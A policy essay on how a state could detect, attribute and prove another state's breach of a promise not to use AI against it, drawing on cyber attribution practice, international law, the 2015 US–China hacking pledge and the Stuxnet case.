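# Detecting and Proving Breaches of Promises Not to Use AI Against Another State

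## What a non-use assurance promises and what it takes to show a breach

A non-use assurance is a state's promise not to use advanced AI to attack, sabotage or manipulate another state. It would most likely be half of a bargain. One country, the restraining state, agrees not to develop frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), giving up tools it might have wanted for its own defence. In return, another country, the assuring state, usually a leading AI power, promises not to use the frontier AI it continues to develop against the restraining state. Inspectors can look for violations by the restraining state, because training frontier AI takes large data centres full of specialised chips. The assuring state's promise is harder to check, because it covers future conduct of a kind that governments hide, especially hacking and covert persuasion.

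Non-use assurances for AI have a nuclear precedent. In 1995, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises each declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members, though four made an exception for a country that attacks alongside a nuclear ally. Diplomats call such declarations negative security assurances. Nobody has had to work out whether a state had secretly broken one.

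### Promises so far

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have given or formally proposed a non-use assurance for AI. The leaders of the two largest AI powers, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to less at their September 2026 summit in Washington: a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to try to avoid accidents. US officials have also suggested cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.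 Such monitoring might help a victim notice an attack, but it would not commit any state to refrain from one.

On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government could keep that commitment and still use AI against anyone, as long as a person approved the decision.

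Researchers have gone further than governments. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival. The promise is meant to reassure countries that might start a war to stop the US from getting too far ahead. It covers only threats to survival, so causing a power cut would not break it. Two of the difficulties they describe also apply to smaller promises. Penalties that once restrained a country may no longer hurt it once it becomes much stronger, and a country's intentions change with the people who run it. One of their remedies is to promise in public, so that breaking the promise damages the leading country's reputation. The amount of damage depends on other people finding out, so a breach that nobody can prove does very little.

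Inspectors might be able to catch a breach earlier by checking the assuring state's own computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with tamper-resistant modules that can prove to outsiders what they have been computing, considers something close to a non-use assurance, which it calls a "sovereignty guarantee". A state would promise not to deploy powerful offensive capabilities that threaten others, and the chips would help to show that its AI-based weapons refuse offensive tasks. The study ranks this among its most speculative ideas and concedes that misuse often lies in what people do with a computation's results. A model that looks for vulnerabilities in a power company's software does much the same computation whether the company or an enemy is running it. So for now, evidence of a breach will mostly have to come from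 the victim's side.

### One power cut, four questions

A nuclear blast is unmistakable, satellites detect missile launches, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. A bomb smuggled in by truck would be harder to trace, but the list of suspects would still be short. The state behind a conventional attack can usually be identified too. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan 2014), the article most later work on the subject starts from, gives the example of an air raid on an experimental nuclear facility in Syria. Observers could identify the F-15s as Israeli from the aircraft type, the flight path and the geography, without knowing any pilot's name. Cyber operations have no uniforms or markings, and a server's location is weak evidence of who is responsible because anyone can rent a server anywhere.

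The victim of a suspected breach has to answer four questions. Did an operation happen? Did the attacker use AI in a way the promise forbids? Which state is responsible? Can the victim show all this to others well enough for a response to follow?

In an invented case, a restraining state of nine million people loses power across its capital region at six on a January evening. Protective relays, which disconnect a line before it burns out, trip at four substations within two seconds, and the power stays out for eleven hours.

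It can be hard to tell whether an operation happened at all. Relays also trip because of surges, bad software updates and wrong settings. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, Spain's government took seven weeks to publish its findings, and found no sign of a cyberattack. In the invented case, engineers discover after three weeks that someone changed the relay settings through a maintenance account at three in the morning, eleven days before the failure, while the account's owner was asleep. If the intruder had wiped the logs, the inquiry would probably have blamed a faulty configuration and closed.

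The victim must next show that the attacker used AI. The logs show an intruder who tried hundreds of machines and corrected each failed command in under a second, faster than anyone types. That suggests an AI agent, a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. But ordinary attack scripts are fast too, and an operator can tell an agent to work slowly. The forbidden use may also have left no trace in the victim's network. For example, a model may have found the flaw in the relay software months earlier, in a data centre abroad, and human operators may have done the rest by hand.

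Experts can disagree about whether AI was used, even in famous cases. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the movements of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside US infrastructure, as AI-driven. Microsoft, which exposed the campaign in 2023, described people typing commands and using tools already on the machines.

Negotiators could avoid this problem by banning the sabotage regardless of the tool used, so the victim would no longer have to prove anything about AI. But the assuring state would then be giving up a whole class of cyber operations against that country, which is a much bigger commitment than promising not to use AI for them.

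The evidence in the invented case does not establish which state is responsible. The commands came from a rented server in a third country. The malicious code resembles a tool that researchers associate with an intelligence agency of the assuring state, but that tool leaked online two years ago, so any competent group could have used it. A rival of the assuring state might have used it as a false flag to wreck the bargain. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, no developer would have a record of the session.

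Then a friendly intelligence service offers a recording of a call it intercepted, in which an officer of the assuring state discusses the substations. The service will share the recording only if nobody outside the cabinet hears of it. The government is now fairly sure, but it has almost nothing new to show anyone else. The case fails if any one of the four questions fails, so the chance of proving a breach is the product of four chances, each below one.

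### How investigators find an author

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is responsible for it. Rid and Buchanan think attribution is a matter of degree, not a puzzle that investigators either solve or don't, as people often assume. Its quality depends on the range of skills and sources available to a government and on how much the government wants an answer. Technicians ask how the intruder got in. Analysts above them work out what sort of operation it was and what sort of attacker would mount it. Political leaders want to know who was responsible and why.

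Investigators usually begin with indicators of compromise, technical traces that let others check for the same intruder. An indicator may be a server address, the digital signature of a malicious file, or a recurring pattern of behaviour, such as a certain style of deceptive email followed by a certain kind of remote login. Investigators then look for repetition, because intruders reuse servers and code to save effort. Intruders also keep regular working hours. US prosecutors noted in a 2014 indictment of five Chinese military officers that the officers' control servers were inactive overnight, at weekends and over lunch, Shanghai time.

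Investigators can sometimes trace an operation to a person. The security company CrowdStrike followed the nickname "cpyy" to registration records in the name of Chen Ping, and from there to an online photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" showed military hats and a building. The company's researcher located the building in Shanghai, where it was the headquarters of a People's Liberation Army unit.

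AI agents could undermine some of these methods because an agent doesn't need breaks or keep personal photos. An "advanced persistent threat" (APT) is a skilled, long-term intruder. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues more broadly that attackers who hand their work to AI agents may converge on the same techniques, and that the habits investigators use to tell groups apart would then fade. It is uncertain how far this has happened in real operations.

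Forensic traces rarely show who gave the order, so governments use secret intelligence to find out. In the late 1990s, foreign intruders got into the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in a campaign that investigators named Moonlight Maze. The Americans added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead imagery to the digital evidence, and checked whether particular buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. They needed this wider collection to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with strong intelligence agencies can attribute attacks better than even very capable companies.

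That is a problem for a restraining state, which may have no satellites and only a small signals agency. The country best placed to help it might be the one it suspects, or that country's ally. The assuring state's main rival would have an obvious motive of its own for helping.

Investigators also become less certain as they move from technical evidence to motive and orders. Logs can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to infer why the intruder did it and who gave the orders, and prejudice can affect those inferences. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and leap to the conclusion that Iran directed them. A restraining state that already resents its bargain could make a similar leap.

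A government that has identified who broke the promise must still decide whether to say so publicly. Public attribution, a government's open statement that a named state was responsible, can make an attacker abandon an operation or change its methods. It can also expose the source of the evidence and oblige the accuser to respond, which is awkward when the accused state is much stronger. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is "what states make of it", meaning that the political stakes, above all the damage done, determine how much effort a state puts into it. Small breaches may therefore never be properly investigated.

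Despite these difficulties, investigators have attributed much of the significant cyber activity, contrary to the usual belief, as Egloff and Smeets observe in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. But the record includes only operations that somebody noticed, so it overstates how often investigators succeed. The methods above also take weeks at best. US and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that a military cyber operation launched by an AI system could leave Washington or Beijing minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

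### What the law asks for

Even if investigators find out who launched the agent, they must still establish whether that person's conduct counts as the state's own under international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out rules for this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army or intelligence service, counts as the state's. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as the state's only if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

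The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set a strict test for control in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought over US support for the Contra rebels. The US had financed, organised and equipped the rebels and helped select their targets, but the Court held that even this did not make their abuses acts of the US. Nicaragua would have had to show that the US had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred.

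Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that neither article depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. If a military cyber command launched the agent that tripped the relays, article 4 is enough to attribute the act to the state. If a contractor or patriotic hackers launched it, the victim has to meet the Nicaragua test, which gives a state that wants to cheat a strong reason to use contractors.

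The International Court of Justice allows a victim state to rely on circumstantial evidence, so long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt, because a victim can seldom get direct proof from territory that another state controls. The Court took this approach in its first case, Corfu Channel. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines, but the Court held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania watched the strait so closely that nobody could have mined it without Albanian knowledge, and Albania had warned no one. Britain had gathered some of its evidence by sweeping the strait for mines without Albania's consent. The Court ruled the sweep unlawful but still used the evidence, which may be relevant to a government whose best proof comes from hacking the attacker's servers.

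The Court has required stronger evidence for the gravest accusations. In the Bosnian Genocide case (2007), it required "fully conclusive" evidence both of the acts and of their attribution to Serbia. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica and that Serbia had given those forces military and financial support. It did not find that Serbia had directed the killings, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent them.

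In both cases the victim could not prove that the accused state had committed the act itself, and won by showing that the state had breached a duty to warn or to prevent. Drafters of a non-use assurance could copy that by having the assuring state also promise to stop anyone on its territory from using AI against the restraining state. The victim could then win without showing who gave the order, though it would still have to show that the assuring state knew, or ought to have known, what was happening. The drafters would also need a clause accepting the Court's jurisdiction, since it hears only states that have consented. It is unclear whether the judges would treat an eleven-hour power cut as one of the gravest charges, which require a higher standard of proof.

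The standard is looser outside court. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that tracing a cyber operation to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to blame that state. The group also agreed that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", but did not specify to whom or how fully. Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution. Diplomats may soon argue over the same unsettled questions for AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines what the cyber norms could offer future talks on military AI.

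### Whose system, who deployed it, who commanded it

An operation run by an AI agent can have a builder, an operator and a commander in three different places, and a finding about one proves nothing about the others. A framework proposed by Malik and colleagues in October 2026 therefore has separate tests for which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Investigators can establish whose system it was from forensic markers that converge on one state, and who deployed it from a deployment record that identifies the responsible unit or commander. For command, they must show that the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps against their unlawful use.

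Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* had already drawn a similar distinction between the machine, the person at the keys and the party ultimately responsible. The newer proposal adds a legal test for each level and a set of worked cases, which are discouraging. Malik and colleagues consider the technical question resolved for NotPetya, the 2017 malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage, because a 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers pointed to reused code and shared infrastructure. But the public record documents neither the deployment decision nor the chain of command. For Volt Typhoon, they rate even the technical evidence as weak, because the intruders used tools already on the machines and so left few traces.

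The records that would fill these gaps are in the accused state's classified files. As a partial solution, Malik and colleagues suggest requiring a government to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system for offensive use. Of the six democratic oversight bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive the notice today. Even if all of them could, a foreign victim would get at best a redacted summary.

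A restraining state does not need to prove all three levels. The command test comes from the law on individual criminal guilt, whereas under article 4 it is enough to show that one of the other state's organs deployed the system. Command still matters for choosing a response, since a government may want to treat a deployment by a rogue unit differently from one ordered by a president. Whose system it was is the weakest of the three as evidence of a breach, because a model built in one country may run on servers in another on the orders of a third.

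### Convincing oneself, one's allies and a court

How much evidence is enough depends on the audience. A government has private confidence when its own officials, with access to all its secret sources, believe they know who did it. On that basis it can repair its grid, complain quietly to the assuring state, or restart its AI programme. Restarting is the remedy it controls most fully, but also the most dangerous, because outsiders who have not seen the evidence will conclude that the restraining state broke the deal. The law offers little protection, because a state that retaliates on its own assessment does so at its own risk and becomes the wrongdoer if that assessment is mistaken.

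A government alleging a breach can show its allies more evidence than it can show the public. It can give them indicators of compromise to check against their own networks, and may get permission to show them an intelligence summary privately. If several allies independently reach the same conclusion, they could make a joint accusation or impose joint sanctions. This works less well when the state that gave the assurance is the ally the others depend on. An international investigating body, like the one that identifies users of chemical weapons in Syria, might be more convincing to countries that trust neither side.

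A tribunal asks for evidence that the accused can examine and challenge. An intercepted call that must stay secret is useless there, and an intelligence service that releases one may lose the source. In the hypothetical case, the recording is enough to convince the government, and the relay logs and server address might persuade two or three allies. No witness would be willing to testify, so the judges would have only the logs and a tool that had leaked two years earlier.

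## The 2015 US–China pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to hack for commercial gain. This pledge is the closest precedent for a promise not to use AI against another state, because each country gave up one use of a capability that it could deny using, and neither could inspect the other. The pledge was more balanced than one over AI would be, since both countries made the same promise and kept their ability to hack.

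### What the two presidents agreed

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the pledge in Washington on 25 September. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets or other confidential business information through hacking, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge therefore covered only theft intended to help businesses compete. Without breaking it, a Chinese agency could steal the plans of a fighter jet for the air force, and an American agency could read a foreign oil company's email to learn what that company's government was planning.

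Ordinary espionage therefore stayed outside the deal. Earlier that year, US officials had discovered that intruders they believed to be Chinese had copied the records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which held federal employees' background checks. The pledge would not have covered this theft, because such records are useful to spies rather than companies. American spies had reasons to want such thefts left out. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, had said that he would have taken the Chinese equivalent without a second thought.

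The rest of the cyber text dealt with police work. Each government would answer the other's requests for help with investigations, ministers would meet twice a year to review the answers, and officials could use a hotline if problems arose with a request. The two sides did not define what would count as evidence of a breach, appoint anyone to decide whether a breach had occurred, or set a penalty.

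Obama and Xi described the promise differently. In the transcript of the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama limits it to theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, speaking through an interpreter, rules out online theft of intellectual property without mentioning a purpose. Taken literally, Xi promised more than he had agreed to. But he had also told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, and Obama said he completely understood. This caveat and the word "knowingly" in the pledge gave Beijing a ready answer to any accusation against a contractor.

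If Xi's account of the facts was true, he had given up very little by making the pledge. Before the visit he told The Wall Street Journal in writing that the Chinese government did not steal commercial secrets in any form. Richard Bejtlich, a strategist at the American security company FireEye, quoted this answer in a *Statement for the Record* to the U.S. House of Representatives (2015). A government that denies ever having done something can promise not to do it without admitting anything. The denial also leaves the other side with no agreed baseline for measuring improvement.

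Obama kept the threat of sanctions in reserve. The question, he told reporters, was "are words followed by actions?"

### Counting intrusions

Bejtlich's employer, FireEye, published the most detailed public answer nine months later. *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 network compromises, defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 hit organisations in the United States and 80 hit organisations in 25 other places.

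The analysts then plotted how many compromises were active in each month. The number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters, in a story Fortune ran as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), described this as a 90% fall in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

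In March 2015, Bejtlich had told Congress in an earlier *Statement for the Record* (2015) that FireEye had 3,100 customers in 67 countries, including 200 of the Fortune 500, and that its consulting arm, Mandiant, had carried out 226 investigations the year before. FireEye's count of compromises drew on those investigations, on networks it monitored for clients, and on data from its security products. But these were paying customers, not a representative sample of possible victims. FireEye published no figure for compromises per customer, so readers cannot tell how much changes in its client list affected the trend.

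The last months of the graph are the least reliable because companies usually find intruders late. Mandiant's own median time from break-in to discovery was 146 days in 2015, so a report published in June 2016 would have missed many of that spring's break-ins. The national security blog emptywheel raised this problem at the time, and also complained that FireEye had not shown where the decline occurred. The total combined break-ins at public bodies and private companies, so a fall in spying on ministries, which the pledge allowed, would have looked the same as a fall in the theft of trade secrets, which it prohibited.

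A press comparison made the drop look even steeper. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compared the 13 China-based groups that broke into companies in the US, Europe and Japan after September 2015 with the 60 to 70 groups that FireEye had tracked in 2013. But the 13 are only the groups that FireEye caught inside corporate networks in those three regions, and others were active in Russia and around Asia in the same months.

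The bigger difficulty is that FireEye counted intrusions, while the pledge banned theft. *Redline Drawn* describes ten cases or clusters of cases from around the time of the pledge to the following spring. Intruders installed back doors at a US healthcare organisation, harvested passwords at a European logistics company, and gathered files on navigation software at a US technology company, probably to steal them. FireEye did not report seeing business data leave the network after the pledge in any of the ten. All ten might have been preparation for commercial theft, and possibly none broke the pledge.

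FireEye sold protection against Chinese hackers, so reporting a decline in their activity went against its commercial interest. That summer the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million and laid off staff, as IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reported. A sceptic could answer that a shrinking threat is a more flattering explanation for slow sales than a better competitor. On balance, the finding still looks more credible because it came from a company that stood to lose business by it.

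The US government had far better sources than any company, but a senior official told Reuters in June 2016 that the government was not ready to say China was fully complying and was "still doing an assessment". Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that China opposed and cracked down on commercial cyber-espionage "in all forms", according to Carrier Management (2016).

### Why the intrusions fell

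The decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and the published monthly figures show that nearly half of it had happened by July 2015. FireEye saw a further dip before Xi's visit, and suspected that someone might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment at the summit. The pledge can therefore explain at most the part of the decline after July 2015, which is also the part that late discovery of intrusions distorts most.

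American pressure fits the dates better. On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army for hacking US companies, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel, and the decline began within weeks. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and on those who profit from them. By late August newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and in September Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, gave the threat of sanctions part of the credit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. On this reading, Xi signed the pledge partly to avoid sanctions, and it would last as long as he feared them.

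Xi also had his own reasons to curb the hacking. He was centralising the army's cyber units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private ends, which in some units apparently included hacking for paying clients. At the end of 2015 he placed the army's cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) suggests that the American indictment helped him by drawing attention to this moonlighting. If so, the decline can't sensibly be credited to Washington or Xi alone, since each made the other's work easier. The pattern of indictments also fits a reorganisation. The 2014 indictment named army officers, while most of the later American indictments over stolen business secrets name people working with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

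One possible explanation is that the hackers carried on and hid better. An internal report by the Overseas Security Advisory Council, a partnership between the State Department and American companies, attributed the statistical decline to covert tools and methods, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'*. FireEye at least partly disagreed, because it had seen no coordinated change in how the groups worked, and one of them had attacked chemical companies for two years without changing its tools. But FireEye had also seen a group replace its exposed tools with ones that were harder to detect. A company that looks for intruders by their known methods would struggle to notice those who switch to unknown ones.

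The stealth theory gets some support from a campaign that researchers at PwC and BAE Systems exposed in April 2017, ten months after FireEye's report. From at least 2014 and throughout the supposed lull, a group known as APT10 broke into managed service providers, the contractors that run other companies' computer systems, and used stolen administrator passwords to move into their clients' systems. To a client, such an intruder looks like the contractor doing maintenance.

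Most likely, the Chinese army's noisy, badly disciplined hacking fell for reasons that mostly predate the pledge, and some of the remaining hacking moved to stealthier groups. It is unclear how much the pledge itself contributed. A restraining state that saw fewer attacks after a non-use assurance would face the same uncertainty about the assurance's effect, and it would probably have no equivalent of FireEye or the National Security Agency to consult.

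### The accusations of 2018

In October 2017 the Trump administration and China both said they would continue implementing the 2015 understanding. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of violating it, in a report under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs. The State Department had not reached a verdict by July, when Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, reported that it was still monitoring China's adherence and might seek more dialogue. In a November update to the Section 301 report, the Trade Representative found that the hacking had continued.

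The most specific accusation came on 20 December 2018, when prosecutors unsealed charges against two alleged members of APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the ministry's bureau there. Through the service providers, the group allegedly reached clients in at least twelve countries, including a bank, a biotechnology company, a mining company and a car-parts supplier. In an older campaign that began around 2006, it allegedly broke into computers at more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies and took hundreds of gigabytes of data from some of them.

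Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that this activity violated the 2015 commitment. He had to show that the hackers meant to help Chinese companies, and his evidence was indirect. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, he points out that many of the victims worked in sectors that China's industrial plan, "Made in China 2025", had marked for development. The inference is reasonable but loose, because the plan's ten sectors include aerospace, shipping, new materials and information technology, which would interest any military intelligence service, and do not include banking or mining. The same indictment also accuses the group of taking the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which is traditional espionage.

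In 2014 prosecutors had accused the army officers of economic espionage, which requires proof of whom the theft was meant to benefit. They charged Zhu and Zhang with conspiracy to hack, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft, none of which required proof of where the stolen files ended up. A trial was unlikely in any case, because both men lived in China, which does not extradite its citizens. The indictment served as an unusually detailed public attribution, but it never put the alleged breach of the pledge before a judge.

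China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of inventing the facts, denied that China had ever taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, and brought up America's own record of hacking. SecurityWeek reported that Britain and other allies joined the United States in blaming China's Ministry of State Security. China had given Britain a similar pledge in October 2015, and the G20 had adopted much the same language a month later, so these allies had their own interest in the matter. China faced more accusers when it appeared to break the promise because it had made it to many countries.

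China faced few penalties for breaching the pledge. ETCentric's *U.S. Charges Members of China's Elite APT10 with Hacking* (2018) reported that the US held off sanctioning those who had benefited from the hacks. The Congressional Research Service told the Senate Finance Committee that the US had not taken cyber theft to the World Trade Organization's dispute system, although it had brought a case there over technology licensing. A trade panel would have wanted proof, and the law firm Akin Gump had warned in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* (2015) that the US might not always want to document its evidence, for fear of compromising intelligence. The US did impose tariffs from July 2018, after the Section 301 report, but they responded to four complaints, only one of which was hacking, so it is impossible to say how much they penalized the breach itself.

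The accusations continued in July 2020, when the Justice Department announced charges against two more men in *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. It alleged that they had hacked both for the ministry and for personal profit, so it is hard to say which of their thefts the state "knowingly" supported. In 2024 the department charged seven members of another group, which it accused of supporting the ministry's economic espionage among other aims. This time the Treasury sanctioned two of them the same day, according to the department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*.

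The first formal finding of a breach came thirty months after the pledge, and the indictment came nine months later. The United States could tolerate the delay, but a country that had given up frontier AI in exchange for a promise would have fallen thirty months further behind before anyone confirmed that the promise had been broken.

### Purpose, means or effect

A company that detects its files being sent to a server in Tianjin can tell what was taken, but not who will use it. Stolen navigation software could go to a missile designer or a maker of civilian drones, and in China the same state-owned group may employ both. FireEye called this a "gray area" and conceded that it could not firmly classify such thefts without seeing what happened to the data.

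Investigators can sometimes show that a theft had a commercial purpose. In 2011 American Superconductor found its stolen control software running in wind turbines made by its Chinese customer Sinovel, and in 2018 a US jury convicted Sinovel of the theft. But that case involved a bribed insider, who could be caught and questioned, and a product that the victim's own engineers could examine. A company that uses stolen pricing data or a stolen negotiating strategy leaves no such product to examine.

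The Americans chose a test based on the purpose of the spying, which victims could hardly ever apply, mainly because it protected activities they wanted to continue. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the National Security Agency had spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. US officials replied that they did not pass such material to American companies. A ban based on purpose covered China's practices but not America's. The assuring state in an AI bargain will also look for wording that barely limits its own activities.

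A promise not to use AI bans a means rather than a purpose. In one respect that is an improvement, because a means can leave traces in the victim's or the AI developer's logs at the time of the attack, whereas a purpose may not become clear for years. But those traces are often ambiguous, and it is getting harder to define what counts as using AI as hackers adopt it for routine work. For example, an officer might ask a chatbot to fix a bug in a script, then carry out the sabotage by hand. If that counts, the state making the promise has in effect renounced nearly all hacking against the other country. If only autonomous agents count, it can have a person approve the AI's actions and claim to have complied.

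The third option is for the assuring state to promise not to cause certain effects, such as disrupting the other country's power, water, hospitals or vote counting, through any cyber operation. The victim of the hypothetical power cut would then not have to prove that AI was involved.

Great powers have accepted similar wording before, at least in writing. In the same 2015 fact sheet, Washington and Beijing welcomed a UN experts' report that includes a norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure. But the norm is voluntary and covers only conduct that already breaks international law, so a state could still attack a power grid it considered a lawful target in war.

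The assuring state would object that such a promise reaches well beyond AI. Its generals would want exceptions for self-defence and for wars in which the restraining state sides with the enemy, and every exception would reopen an argument about motives. Effects are also a poor guide to some breaches. A dormant implant in a water system has had no effect yet, and the effect of covert propaganda on an election is hard to measure. A promise worded in terms of effects suits sabotage, but spying and manipulation would need some other test.

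A short list of targets in a single country would restrict a state much less than a general ban, and a state that doesn't want to black out its partner's hospitals might accept one. If it refuses even that, the restraining state learns something useful before giving anything up. Negotiators could also keep the promise about AI but shift the burden of proof. Once investigators traced a blackout to the assuring state, everyone would presume that it had used AI unless it opened its records to show otherwise. The assuring state would dislike having to prove a negative and would protest that its records are secret. But to argue that it had not used AI, it would first have to admit causing the blackout by other means.

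## Stuxnet and Belgacom: how targets learned of operations by leading powers

The United States had the National Security Agency (NSA) and a large security industry to help check China's pledge. Iran in 2008 and Belgium in 2012 had much less, and stronger governments had access to their computers without their knowledge. The US, Israel and Britain had not promised to stay out, so neither operation broke a non-use assurance. But a restraining state would probably learn of a breach much as Iran and Belgium did, and face the same problems afterwards.

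### Centrifuges that broke too often

Iran's plant at Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, cylinders that spin at supersonic speeds. Its standard model, the IR-1, often broke down on its own, and American and Israeli planners took advantage of this. Their malware, which researchers later named Stuxnet, took over the industrial computers that ran the centrifuges and strained the machines until some failed. Meanwhile, it sent normal readings to the control room.

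Symantec, an American security company, found that the oldest known version of Stuxnet was in development by November 2005 and had been released by November 2007. That version secretly closed valves in the plant. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it targeted six of the 18 groups of linked centrifuges in one part of the plant, and could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. Later versions instead changed the centrifuges' speed, running them too fast for fifteen minutes, leaving them alone for about four weeks, then slowing them down for fifty minutes. An engineer looking for the fault the next morning would have found everything running properly.

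*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a Red Cross teaching case, reprints long extracts from David Sanger's June 2012 New York Times article, the best-known account of the Stuxnet operation. One of the operation's architects told Sanger that the planners expected Iran to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". When centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, American intercepts showed that the Iranians were baffled, partly because no two attacks were exactly alike. Sanger was also told that Iran came to distrust its instruments so much that it posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

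The best public estimate of the damage comes from counts of Iran's centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, recorded a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010, Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of service. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that these centrifuges had broken, and judged that this was too many breakages even for the IR-1, a fragile model. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but did not conclude that it was the cause.

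Sanger's sources also reported a loss of just under 1,000 centrifuges, but they dated it to the summer of 2010, after the code had become public. Van Dine describes unusually high breakage throughout late 2009 and 2010, so both dates could be right. The earlier loss has better support, because inspectors counted those machines. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. A victim may have reasons to play down the damage, and Iran did not want to publicise how badly its programme was going.

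The inspectors were at Natanz to monitor Iran, but they produced the best evidence of what someone else had done to it. They knew how many centrifuges were gone, but they could not have explained the breakdowns, because their counts contained no sign of malware. A restraining state that hosts inspectors might also get evidence of an operation against it, particularly if it lets them record breakdowns as well as equipment.

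### How the code got out

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found Stuxnet while helping a customer in Iran whose computers kept restarting. Sanger's sources said a programming error had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz and from there to the internet. Researchers in several countries analyzed the code and had worked out by November that it was built to disrupt centrifuges like those at Natanz.

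It is still unclear when Iran realised it was under attack. Ali Akbar Salehi, who then ran its Atomic Energy Organization, said in November 2010 that "Westerners" had sent a virus to its nuclear sites more than a year earlier. If Iran knew by then, it had not managed to stop the virus. If the worm had stayed inside the plant, as its makers intended, outsiders might still attribute the broken centrifuges to poor workmanship.

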